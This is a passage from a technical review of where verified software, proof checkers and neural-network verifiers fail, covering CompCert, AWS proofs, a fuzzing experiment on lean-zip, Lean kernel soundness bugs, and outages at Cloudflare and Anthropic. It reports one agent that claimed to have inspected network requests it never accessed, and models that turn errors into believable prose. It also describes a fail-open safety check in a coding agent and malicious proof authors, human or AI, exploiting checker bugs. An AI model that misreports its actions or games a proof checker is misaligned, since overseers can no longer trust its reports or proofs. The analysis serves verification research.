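Fonseca and colleagues point out that these faults lay outside the part of the verifier that does the reasoning, but they did not search that part. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, adds further specification gaps, including one in FSCQ, a verified file system. Its specification did not define which error code a failed operation must return, so a program that uses the code to decide what to do next cannot rely on the proof to ensure the code is correct.

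### Random programs for a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the program it produces behaves as its source code requires. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested it along with ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. The testers compile each program with several compilers, run the compiled versions, and compare their outputs. If two outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, so the testers don't need to know the correct output in advance.

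Fonseca and colleagues report that random testing of C compilers found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, a formally verified compiler. According to MIT, the CompCert bugs were in its unverified parts. These parts included the front end, which translates C source code into the first formal language that the proof covers. If the front end misreads a number as unsigned, the verified stages preserve the mistake, and the executable is wrong even though the theorem linking their input to their output holds.

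### AWS's verified C library

In *Verifying Verified Code*, Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) looked for faults in the proofs themselves. They examined the proofs for aws-c-common, a library of data structures and error-handling routines that much of AWS's other C software relies on. AWS had written 169 "unit proofs" for it. A unit proof looks like an ordinary C test but leaves the inputs unspecified, and a verifier searches for any input, up to a size limit, that makes a check fail.

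The team moved all 169 proofs to a second verifier, SeaHorn, and most of them to two other tools, including a fuzzer. The work took a year. They report "no new bugs" in the library but several errors in its specifications. One of their reports led AWS to review its other proofs of this type, and AWS found and fixed many similar problems.

One error was in the proof for a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers, a and b, and returns an error if the product is too large. The proof checked that the sum was too large whenever the function returned an error, when it should have checked the product. To save time, AWS had also limited a to two values, 0 and the maximum, 2⁶⁴ − 1. The wrong check passed because the function never returns an error when a is 0, and when a is the maximum, every b that makes the product too large also makes the sum too large.

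SeaHorn was fast enough to run without the limit, and it found a counterexample. For instance, if a = 2⁶³ and b = 2, the product, 2⁶⁴, overflows but the sum does not. AWS then corrected the check, which exposed another weakness. When AWS compiles the library for verification, it replaces the multiplication code with the verifier's own overflow test, so the corrected proof compares that test with itself and does not cover the code that customers run.

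Another error had survived for at least two years because nobody had considered what happens when memory runs out. A byte buffer in the library has a capacity, a length in use and a pointer to its memory. The rule for a valid buffer should have required enough memory for the full capacity, but it required only enough for the length in use, so a buffer with a capacity of 100 bytes, a length of zero and no memory counted as valid. Unit tests could not reveal this because every correct buffer also satisfies the weaker rule.

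Priya and colleagues found it by accident. In their first model, requests for memory always succeeded, and SeaHorn warned that some checks could never be reached. When they changed the model so that any request might fail, a proof that used the rule broke. The change also exposed a faulty comparison of empty strings in a helper function.

Test coverage was of limited help. In a proof about a priority queue, the authors wrote "and" where they meant "or", so one check applied only when a number was both below b − 5 and at least b + 5, which is impossible. AWS's coverage report showed that the check never ran, but people still overlooked the mistake for at least two years. Lines can stay uncovered for harmless reasons, so a coverage report does not give a clear pass or fail.

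The statement that the library had no new bugs needs a qualification. In an appendix, Priya and colleagues describe a function that checks whether a block of memory contains only zeros. The function reads the memory in a way the C standard does not permit, so a compiler could reorder the operations and make the function return the wrong answer. The researchers did not know whether this happens in production. AWS's original proofs missed the problem because the verification build replaced this function too.

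### lean-zip

Humans wrote the systems discussed so far. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, in Lean and proved it correct. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, presented it in the talk *Lean* with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

One of lean-zip's main theorems is that, for every array of less than 1 gigabyte and every compression level, compressing the array and then decompressing the result succeeds and returns the original array. The theorem would also be true if both functions simply returned their input unchanged, so other proofs have to establish that lean-zip follows the zlib format. In a later version that Lean presents, the caller sets a maximum output size, and the theorem covers any array no larger than that.

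The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip. The author first removed the theorems and documentation because the agent might give up early if it learned that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the program, such as ZIP extraction and raw decompression. It started them from 359 sample files and wrote another 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times.

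They found no memory faults in the Lean application code but found two faults elsewhere, both involving an unchecked size field. Each entry in a ZIP file begins with a header that gives the size of the compressed data. lean-zip's archive parser requested that many bytes without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the size first.

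The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, including 24 for bookkeeping. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program writes past the end of that space when it reads in the file. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that month, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

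Neither fault contradicts the theorem. It doesn't cover the archive parser, and it covers the decompressor only on output from lean-zip's own compressor, not on files from an attacker. The overflow occurs in code that the theorem assumes to be correct. In Lean's logic, an array's length is a whole number with no upper limit, so adding 24 to it always gives a larger number.

The experiment mainly tested Lean and its runtime, so the absence of memory faults is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems. Lean is memory-safe, and even an unproved Lean program should rarely write outside its arrays. The fuzzers and their companion tools also checked for crashes and memory errors, so they would have missed a decompressor that quietly returned the wrong bytes, which is exactly the error the theorem rules out.

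In the Hacker News thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), a reader, ctmnt, objected to the post's title because its author had found no bugs in the proven code. The objection is fair, and the post adds to the confusion by calling everything left after the theorems were removed "purely the verified code" and only later explaining that the archive parser never had any theorems. But de Moura's slogan can cause the same misunderstanding. "Every possible input" meant every array under 1 gigabyte that lean-zip had itself compressed, while people who open ZIP files also run the parser and the runtime.

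### Faults in Lean itself

Three months later, people began to find faults in Lean's *kernel*, the core that checks proofs. These faults matter for teams such as Ho and colleagues, who rely on Lean to check proofs that AI agents write. Comparing the faults requires two more terms. A *metaprogram* is code that runs inside Lean and constructs definitions or proofs. *Comparator* is the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs whose author may be dishonest.

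| Fault | What it took to prove a false statement | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel bug fixed in version 4.32.1 | A malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel | Comparator |
| Kernel bug fixed in version 4.32.2 | A malicious metaprogram, even if the user ran comparator | An up-to-date independent checker |
| Mismatch in string slicing, fixed in 4.34.0-rc1 | A proof that accepts the output of compiled code as evidence | Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof |

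Patrick Hulin found the first of these bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the notes for Lean's 22 July release (Lean, 2026). The notes add that a malicious metaprogram in that position could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways, so the bug gave an attacker no new ability.

The second was more serious. The Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" made with AI assistance. Both the kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted it. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports that Lean listed no axioms behind it, so the usual warning sign was missing.

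Skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean team's explanation. When the kernel processed a certain kind of nested data type, it dropped some of the type's parameters from an intermediate definition and never checked them. Nanoda did check them, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed a week before the report to Lean. The false proof's bad step was in an expression that the kernel skipped and the old version of nanoda accepted. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report, and Lean (2026) dates the corrected release to 28 July.

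Brossard concludes that rechecking with an independent program was not enough to catch the fault. The Lean team argues that independent checking still works, because the deception required a different bug in each of two programs. The team's position is stronger, provided that users keep both programs up to date and the programs really are independent. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had adapted that part of the kernel's code.

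Only a metaprogram that bypassed Lean's front end could exploit this bug, because the front end checks the parameters that the kernel skipped. An honest mistake would therefore not have triggered it. The danger comes from an author, human or AI, who will use any route to get a proof accepted. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying, "This is going to keep happening." By 10 August, the notes for version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) listed five soundness bugs, including these two, and a possible sixth. Two of the five affected users of comparator.

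The fault in string slicing is more like a bug in ordinary software. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a function that cuts a piece out of a text. If a program asks for one byte at an extremely high position, Lean's logical definition of the function returns an empty text, while the compiled function returned the whole text. Lean can evaluate an expression using either the definition or the compiled code. Trail of Bits used the definition to prove that the piece was empty and the compiled code to prove that it was not. Because anything follows from a contradiction, Lean also accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long.

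Proofs that rely on compiled code depend on an extra axiom, which a careful reader would have noticed. But the mismatch could also affect a program whose proof doesn't rely on compiled code. A developer could prove from the logical definition alone that a filter handles every position correctly. The list of axioms would look normal, but the compiled filter would still return the whole text for a very high position. Few honest users would send such a number, but an attacker might, as the ZIP header in the lean-zip experiment shows.

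### Two verified cryptographic libraries

Nadim Kobeissi's 2026 audit of libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen, reports 13 vulnerabilities. Nine were in unverified code, and four were in specifications or proof code.

The audit also shows that tests can miss code that runs only on some platforms. Cryptographic libraries often contain two versions of a routine, a fast one that uses a special processor instruction and a fallback for processors that lack it. If every test machine has the instruction, the fallback never runs during testing, however many tests the developers write. This happened with fallback code in libcrux. Coverage measured on such machines applies only to the fast version.

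Bhargavan replied on 12 February 2026 that HACL*'s proof concerns the source code. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint about unverified code, as long as the library's users know which code is verified. It is a weaker answer to the other four vulnerabilities, because an error in a specification can affect everything proved against it.

### Bug counts and failure rates

These results can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because that requires inputs that follow the operational profile (the mix of inputs seen in actual use), and fuzzers deliberately depart from it. Four of the inputs that the fuzzers gave lean-zip caused crashes, or about one in 26 million executions. A user whose files all come from a trusted colleague may never see such a crash, but an attacker can cause one every time by sending the same 156 bytes.

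The counts also depend on where people looked and for how long. Fonseca and colleagues did not search the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifiers, and acknowledge that their results may under-represent faults outside the code and specifications they read. Priya and colleagues say they do not know which specification errors remain. The bugs in Lean's kernel existed long before July 2026, and the number reported rose when capable AI models began helping to search for them.

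Comparing verified and unverified software fairly is even harder. Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems, including ZooKeeper and Cassandra. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The three verified systems had no protocol bugs, which supports the view that proofs prevent them. Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare total bug counts, however, because the unverified systems had many more features and users, and their bugs came from public reports, whereas experts spent eight months searching the verified systems. Researchers at MIT add that unverified systems probably have interface bugs as well.

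The Csmith study comes closest to a fair comparison because it applied the same method to 11 compilers. It found more than 325 bugs, only 11 of them in CompCert, where an equal share would have been about 30. But the compilers differed in size and in how much they tried to optimise, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the proof. The lean-zip experiment had no comparison. A useful one would run the same fuzzers for the same 19 hours on the original zlib and on an unproved version in Lean, and would check the decompressed bytes as well as looking for crashes.

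## Failures in service caused by unhandled errors

Auditors and fuzzers find the bugs they look for, while reports of failures in service show which bugs reached users and how much harm they did. Hardly any of the systems in these reports had a formal proof, so the failures show where faults occur in running software but not how often proofs fail.

### Mishandled errors in five distributed systems

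Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied a random sample of 198 severe failures that users had reported in five systems for storing and processing data on many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They classed 48 of the failures as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access. In 44 of these (92 per cent), the software had explicitly signalled a non-fatal error, through an exception or an error code, and then handled it wrongly. The same was true of only 25 per cent of the non-catastrophic failures.

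In all but one of these cases, the developers' code checked for the error but then handled it incorrectly.

| What was wrong with the error handler | Share of catastrophic failures | What would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| It ignored the error or only logged it | 25% | Code review or a simple tool |
| It caught too broad a class of errors and shut everything down | 8% | Code review or a simple tool |
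| It contained a "TODO" note in place of code | 2% | Code review or a simple tool |
| Its logic was wrong whenever it ran | 23% | Any test that executed it |
| It overlooked a rare situation | 34% | Detailed knowledge of the system |
| Nothing; the failure had another cause | 8% | |

The first four rows add up to the paper's best-known figure, that simple testing of error-handling code could have caught the faults behind 58 per cent of catastrophic failures. "Testing" is a loose word for the first three. In one HBase failure, the program was splitting a table that had grown too large. It removed the old table's entry, a file-system error prevented it from creating the new ones, and the handler wrote "split failed" to the log and carried on. The data was lost. A test that forced this error would pass unless it checked afterwards that the data was still there. Someone reading the handler would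 spot the problem sooner.

Yuan and colleagues therefore wrote a tool, Aspirator, that searches Java programs for the three careless patterns. In nine systems it found 121 bugs and 379 bad practices, with 115 false alarms. They reported 171 of these findings, and developers confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. One HBase handler contained only the comment "Will never happen". The code it guarded built a time range from t to t + 1, which raises an exception if the end comes before the start. That happens when t is the largest number the machine can represent, because t + 1 wraps round. Formal verification would have required a proof that t + 1 is at least t, and attempting that proof would have exposed the overflow.

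The 92 per cent does not measure the chance that a mishandled error ends in catastrophe, because the sample leaves out the many errors that programs handled correctly. HBase alone accounted for 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures. The definition of a catastrophic failure also favours obvious failures. Of the 44 failures in which users saw an incorrect result, only one counted as catastrophic, because a system that keeps giving wrong answers is still available.

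### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. A machine-learning model gives each request a score for how likely it is to come from a bot, and site owners can write rules that block requests by score. The model reads its list of features, the traits of a request that it uses, from a file that the company regenerates every five minutes and sends to every machine. Cloudflare (2025) explains how this file brought down much of its network on 18 November 2025:

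1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see details of some underlying tables.
2. The query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying a database. It now found the underlying copy as well and listed features more than once.
3. The proxy, the program that handles each request, had reserved memory for 200 features. The model normally used about 60, but the new file contained more than 200.
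4. The newest version of the proxy, written in Rust, detected this and produced an error. The code that received the error called "unwrap", a Rust function that extracts a successful result and makes the program panic (stop abruptly) if there isn't one. Visitors got error pages.

Engineers had updated only part of the database, so each run of the query could produce a good or bad file, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The company's engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after they distributed an older file by hand.

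Customers on the older proxy saw no error pages. The bot detector failed there too, but the proxy gave every request a score of zero and continued. Sites with rules against bots therefore blocked real people, but customers who did not use the score saw no effect.

A proof of partial correctness would not have ruled out the crash, because Hoare's logic does not count a crash as a violation. A verifier checking that the program never panics, whatever file it receives, would have rejected the "unwrap" unless the developers could show that the error never occurs. They could have done so by adding the precondition "the file lists at most 200 features". The proof would then succeed, but it would rely on a database query outside the verification boundary to keep the file within that limit. The query depended on an assumption about which tables it could access, which was true until 11:05.

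The older proxy meets the "never panics" specification and would also meet one requiring a numerical score for every request. To exclude its behaviour, the specification must require the proxy to return a number only if the model computed it, and "no score" otherwise. Each site would then need a rule for handling visitors who have no score.

A better specification avoids both outcomes by requiring the loader to install each valid file and, when a file is invalid, to keep the last valid one and raise an alarm. The detector may then miss new kinds of bot until somebody responds to the alarm. The specification must also define "valid" carefully. If the query had merely doubled the 60 features to 120, the file would have stayed within the limit, and the model would have run on a list with every feature repeated. Cloudflare has since promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as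 files from users, and to review how every module of the proxy behaves after an error.

Memory safety is a narrower guarantee. Safe Rust code cannot read or write outside the memory it is allowed to use, so it could not have written a 201st feature over other data. A C program without the size check might have done that and kept running with corrupted memory. But a panic counts as safe behaviour in Rust, so memory safety does not rule out a crash, and it did not prevent lean-zip's parser from crashing either. It also does not ensure that a score of zero is correct.

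Other products that depended on the proxy behaved differently. Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, failed closed, so people who could not log in got an error page instead of the application. Email Security kept delivering mail but detected spam less accurately, because it had lost one source of information about senders. Both choices are defensible, because an intruder in an internal application can do more harm than a few hours without logins, and a lost email usually matters more than an extra piece of spam.

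### Faults in serving Claude

Even the older proxy's failure began with an error that some code could have handled. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that overlapped in August and September 2025, when users still received responses from the company's Claude models, but worse ones.

| Fault | How the served model differed from the intended one | Extent |
|---|---|---|
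| Misrouting | Short requests went to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 from 5 August; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| Misconfigured servers | Tokens that should have been rare became likely, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer | Opus 4 and 4.1 on 25–28 August; Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The step that selects the likeliest tokens sometimes selected the wrong ones | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5; possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

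The compiler bug had the longest history. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the serving software then picks a token. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that this software sometimes dropped the most probable token when it was set to always pick that token. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. As a result, different steps could give different tokens the highest probability.

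A simplified example shows how such a disagreement can remove a token. Suppose one step computes the most likely token's probability as 0.4010, in 32 bits, and sets that as the minimum for keeping a token. The next step stores the same probability in 16 bits, where the nearest available value is about 0.4004. This is below the minimum, so the step discards the token.

Anthropic's engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the disagreement and deleted the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug. To save time, the software found the likeliest tokens with an approximate method, which was supposed to risk errors only among the least likely of them. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version returned completely wrong results. The same code worked correctly on ordinary processors,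 and on TPUs the bug could come and go depending on which operations ran next to it or whether a debugging tool was on. Anthropic switched to an exact method.

The faults were in the routing, the server settings and the compiled code, so a theorem about the network as a mathematical function would have remained true throughout. A proof about Claude's behaviour in service would have had to cover those parts or list them in its trusted base.

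Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and tried changes on a small group of users. Anthropic says these checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer on a benchmark may still be correct. The evaluations were also noisy, symptoms varied between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

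Random variation in a benchmark score can hide these routing errors. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8 per cent of the questions go to the wrong servers, only four answers can be spoiled, which lowers the score by less than one point. At the 16 per cent peak, 80 questions go to the wrong servers. If one in ten of those answers is spoiled, the score falls by 1.6 points, which is still less than one standard deviation.

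The effect on an individual user could be much larger. Routing was "sticky", so if someone's first message went to the wrong server, the rest of the conversation probably would too. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted in that period. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and has added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

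### Error handling around AI agents

An AI agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the ordinary code that sends the model its instructions, interprets its replies and runs the tools it asks for. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied bugs that appear only when the model responds in a particular way and the harness handles that response badly. They started with 32,373 issues from four open-source projects, read 3,037 that had attracted enough discussion, and found 255 such bugs:

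| What the user saw | Bugs |
|---|---|
| A plausible but wrong result, with no warning | 108 |
| A crash | 71 |
| An error message in place of a normal reply | 34 |
| The same failing action over and over | 33 |
| No response | 9 |

The figure in the first row is probably too low, because users can report a silent error only if they notice it. In one case, an agent claimed to have opened a browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. The harness had no record of either action, and the user had never given the agent access to those tools.

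The same model mistake can have different results in different harnesses. When a model called a tool with unsuitable arguments, LangChain usually crashed (11 of 12 bugs). Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model so that it could try again, and 13 of its 29 bugs were endless loops. CrewAI usually displayed the raw error (5 of 7). Chen and colleagues found that developers commonly fixed this type of bug by checking the arguments before running the tool, in effect enforcing a precondition that had been unwritten.

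Returning an error to the model helps only if the model acts on it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested this with faults in which an outside service returns a normal-looking but wrong result. Without protection, seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0 per cent of runs. Attaching a warning to suspect results hardly helped, and agents still reported the suspect number in 64.4 per cent of the runs with a warning. When the harness, rather than the model, decided what to do with a failed result, wrong answers fell to 1.7 per cent for the open models and from 70.2 to 0.5 per cent for three frontier models. These rates come from tasks that contain a fault, so they don't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

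A model can also hide an error that the software did report. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed a single personal-assistant system with 4,286 unit tests and found five classes of silent failure. In the class Wu considers most dangerous, the model turns an error into fluent, believable text for the user.

Retrying is the usual response to a temporary fault, but it can make the fault worse. Yuan and colleagues cite the 2011 outage at Amazon Web Services, in which machines that could not find storage space kept searching for it and overloaded the network further. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes the same pattern among 100 agents that shared a gateway to a model provider. After one brief error, all 100 retried at the same fixed interval and exceeded the provider's rate limit every time. A quarter of the requests failed permanently. The catalogue contains only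 five cases, too few to show how common such failures are.

Retries can also multiply unnoticed. According to *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026), the framework Spring AI retries a failed model call up to three times by default, and a developer who wraps the call in a general-purpose retry library adds a second retry loop around the first. If the outer loop also allows three retries, one request can become 16.

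*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines the points where programs consult a model and attributes 44 per cent of what it calls conflicting verdicts there to fail-open handling. One example is an optional safety check in a coding agent that asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the check returns "allow". Two later guards would block the action if the check raised an exception, but the check converts every failure into an ordinary "allow" instead. A specification for this check would need to state that it returns "allow" only after receiving a readable reply approving the action.

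### Four outcomes and how they appear in tests

An unhandled or badly handled error can crash the program, produce a silent default, start an endless retry or make a check fail open.

| Outcome | Example | Tests that pass despite the fault | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | The newer Cloudflare proxy | Any test with a file of 200 features or fewer | Load a file with 201 features |
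| Silent default | The older proxy's score of zero | A test that checks only that a score comes back | Load the same file, then check the score of a request known to be human |
| Endless retry | The storage machines in 2011 | A test in which the first attempt fails and the second succeeds | Make every attempt fail, and limit the number of attempts |
| Fail-open check | The coding agent's safety check | A forbidden action with the model working, or a permitted action with the model unavailable | Try a forbidden action with the model unavailable |

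A crash is the easiest failure to recognise, since the tester only has to find an input that triggers it, without knowing the right answer. To detect a silent default, the tester must know the right answer, and that answer must differ from the default. If the correct score for the test request were zero, the older proxy would pass.

An endless retry may look like a slow test, and people used to slow tests may run it again. Testing one client with a limit on attempts will reveal an endless loop, but not a retry storm like the one Pandey and Singh describe, which needs many clients retrying at the same moment.

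A fail-open check is a silent default that allows an action when the check breaks. It is easy to miss because a test exposes it only by trying a forbidden action while the check is broken. The NaN filter has the same weakness, since a harmless empty message passes whether or not the filter works. Code coverage doesn't help, because a test that tries a permitted action while the model is unavailable executes the faulty line, gets the expected "allow" and passes.

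Tests never run many of the error handlers in AI-written code. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) collected 4,882 code changes that five AI coding agents had submitted to real projects. They measured test coverage for 1,877 accepted changes that they could build and run. In Python, the tests never executed 81.0 per cent of the 1,356 added lines in blocks that catch exceptions, compared with 63.1 per cent of added assignments. In Java, the tests missed 86.0 per cent of the lines in such blocks and 16.1 per cent of assignments, though the first figure is based on only 43 lines.

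## Experiments on neural network verifiers

A proof about a neural network can mislead its user in two ways. The verifier may have made a mistake, so the theorem is false even for the network as a mathematical function. Or the theorem may be true of that function, but the deployed network computes something slightly different. Researchers have produced both failures on purpose, and an annual competition between verifiers now records some unintentional ones.

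### How a verifier bounds an output

Most neural networks alternate between weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function. The most common one, ReLU, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. A verifier can apply these operations to a whole range of inputs at once.

One example is the network ReLU(x) + 0.5, where x can be any number from −0.1 to 0.1. ReLU turns negative inputs into 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 0.1]. Adding 0.5 gives [0.5, 0.6], which proves that every output is positive.

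This method, *interval bound propagation*, is fast, but its ranges are often too wide because it ignores the fact that neurons share the same input. Consider a second network with the same range for x:

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 0.9) + 0.05

The network's output is always 0.15, because the two neurons rise and fall together. Interval propagation puts the first neuron in [0.9, 1.1] and the second in [0.8, 1.0]. It then allows the smallest first value to occur with the largest second value, and concludes that the output lies in [−0.05, 0.35]. The lower bound is negative, so the result is inconclusive.

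*Linear bound propagation* avoids this by keeping formulas in x instead of numbers. Here both neurons always receive positive inputs, so their formulas are x + 1 and x + 0.9. When the verifier subtracts them, x cancels and the output is exactly 0.15. If a neuron's input can have either sign, the verifier encloses ReLU between two straight lines. For x from −0.1 to 0.1, ReLU(x) is at least 0 and at most (x + 0.1)/2. The gap between the lines loosens the bounds, and the looseness builds up from layer to layer.

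*Branch and bound* splits a problem into smaller cases when the bounds cannot settle it. If the verifier splits the second network's input range at 0, plain interval propagation gives an output in [0.05, 0.25] for each half, which proves the property. A verifier can also split on a neuron, treating positive and negative inputs to it as separate cases. ReLU is a straight line in each case, so that neuron no longer loosens the bounds. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors (GPUs).

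Other verifiers use a general-purpose solver. MIPVerify, for example, writes the network as equations and inequalities, with a variable that can only be 0 or 1 for each ReLU whose case is uncertain. Gurobi, a commercial solver, then looks for the smallest margin between the right label and any other. That margin shows whether any allowed input is misclassified, as the worst point did in the two-pixel example.

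A verifier is *complete* if it proves every true property. Interval propagation is sound but incomplete, as the second network shows. Solvers and branch and bound can be sound and complete because they can keep splitting until they have settled every case, but the number of cases may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes six image classifiers on which α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions undecided, with 1,000 seconds for each question.

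A tool can also be complete but unsound. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of a program that searches for counterexamples and reports "robust" whenever it finds none. It never rejects a robust network, but it accepts every network whose counterexamples it misses. SobolBox, one of the competition's entrants, estimates the range of outputs by sampling and optimisation, and its proofs are "high-confidence but unsound" according to its own description.

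### False proofs about the mathematical model

For years, developers checked a verifier's proofs mainly by comparing them with other tools' answers and by attacking the network. An attack starts from an input and repeatedly changes it to bring the network closer to a wrong label. Both checks are weakest on hard questions. If one verifier reports a proof and all the others run out of time, there is no other answer to compare it with, and a failed attack may have missed an input that the network mislabels.

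In the 2023 competition, no entrant found a counterexample for any question in a benchmark about Vision Transformers, a type of image classifier. The verifier Marabou reported a proof for every question. According to *SoundnessBench*, this result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

*SoundnessBench* builds verification questions with known answers. It trains 26 small networks to misclassify inputs chosen in advance, and keeps one of these counterexamples only if strong attacks fail to find it, including one that makes 1,000 fresh starts of 5,000 steps each. This leaves 206 hidden counterexamples. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of those 206 questions is wrong, and showing this requires no second tool. *SoundnessBench* also includes 260 ordinary questions, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

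Three well-known verifiers produced false proofs. On networks with average-pooling layers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported proofs of 10 of 20 false statements in one of their two modes, and fewer in the other. The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs of 29 of 38 false statements about Vision Transformers and networks that use the tanh function. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither could handle the Vision Transformers.

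The first two tools shared a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that both use to calculate bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across an image and outputs the average inside it at each stop. The library's calculation was correct only if the window moved by exactly its own width. In the benchmark's networks, the window moved by a different distance, and the library returned wrong bounds without any warning. Nobody had written down this precondition or checked it. Code that compared the step size with the window width and raised an error if they differed would have replaced the false proofs with "not supported".

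Because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share a library, they could both give the same wrong answer. The Lean checker that had copied part of the kernel's code had the same weakness. auto_LiRPA's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in how their tool works with Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact cause.

Passing this benchmark is only modest evidence that a verifier is sound. *SoundnessBench* tested the benchmark's sensitivity by adding bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Narrowing the bounds produced no false proof until the reduction reached 26 to 50 per cent, depending on the network. Making the tools discard cases in branch and bound produced none until they discarded 38 to 45 per cent at each step. A verifier with bounds 10 per cent too narrow could therefore pass, although the paper presents these figures as evidence that the benchmark works. The tools also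 left most of the 206 questions undecided, and those questions could not expose a false proof.

Verifiers can also make numerical errors. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks that exploited rounding errors in the solvers that some verifiers use. Szász and colleagues repeated this attack in *No Soundness in the Real World*. It still worked against MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use some form of optimisation, but not against the verifiers that relied on bound propagation.

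### Proofs that fail on the deployed network

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves a theorem about real numbers, whereas the deployed network uses floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision keeps 53. Just above 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, single precision has room only for even numbers. As a result:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0 in single precision, but 1 in double precision.

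The first addition should give 16,777,217, but single precision rounds this back to 16,777,216. The order of operations also matters. If the machine calculates 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, the answer is 1 even in single precision. A neuron may add up thousands of products, and a GPU divides the work among many small processors, so the order of the additions can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

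The resulting differences are usually tiny, but Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that they can be enough to break a robustness guarantee. Part of their argument needs no experiment. The smallest margin in an image's neighbourhood is positive if the network is robust on that image, and negative if the network misclassifies it. If an image of the first kind gradually changes into one of the second, this margin falls continuously from positive to negative, so at some point it must be positive but smaller than the machine's rounding error. At that point the real-number network is robust, but rounding can still change the label of a neighbouring image.

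To find such points, Jia and Rinard darkened ordinary images until MIPVerify only just certified them, then searched nearby images for one that the running network labelled differently. They tried five ways of computing the same layers in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. For each, they found a certified image and a permitted change to it that altered the label. MIPVerify's solver also rounds its numbers, so the experiment does not fully separate the verifier's errors from the network's.

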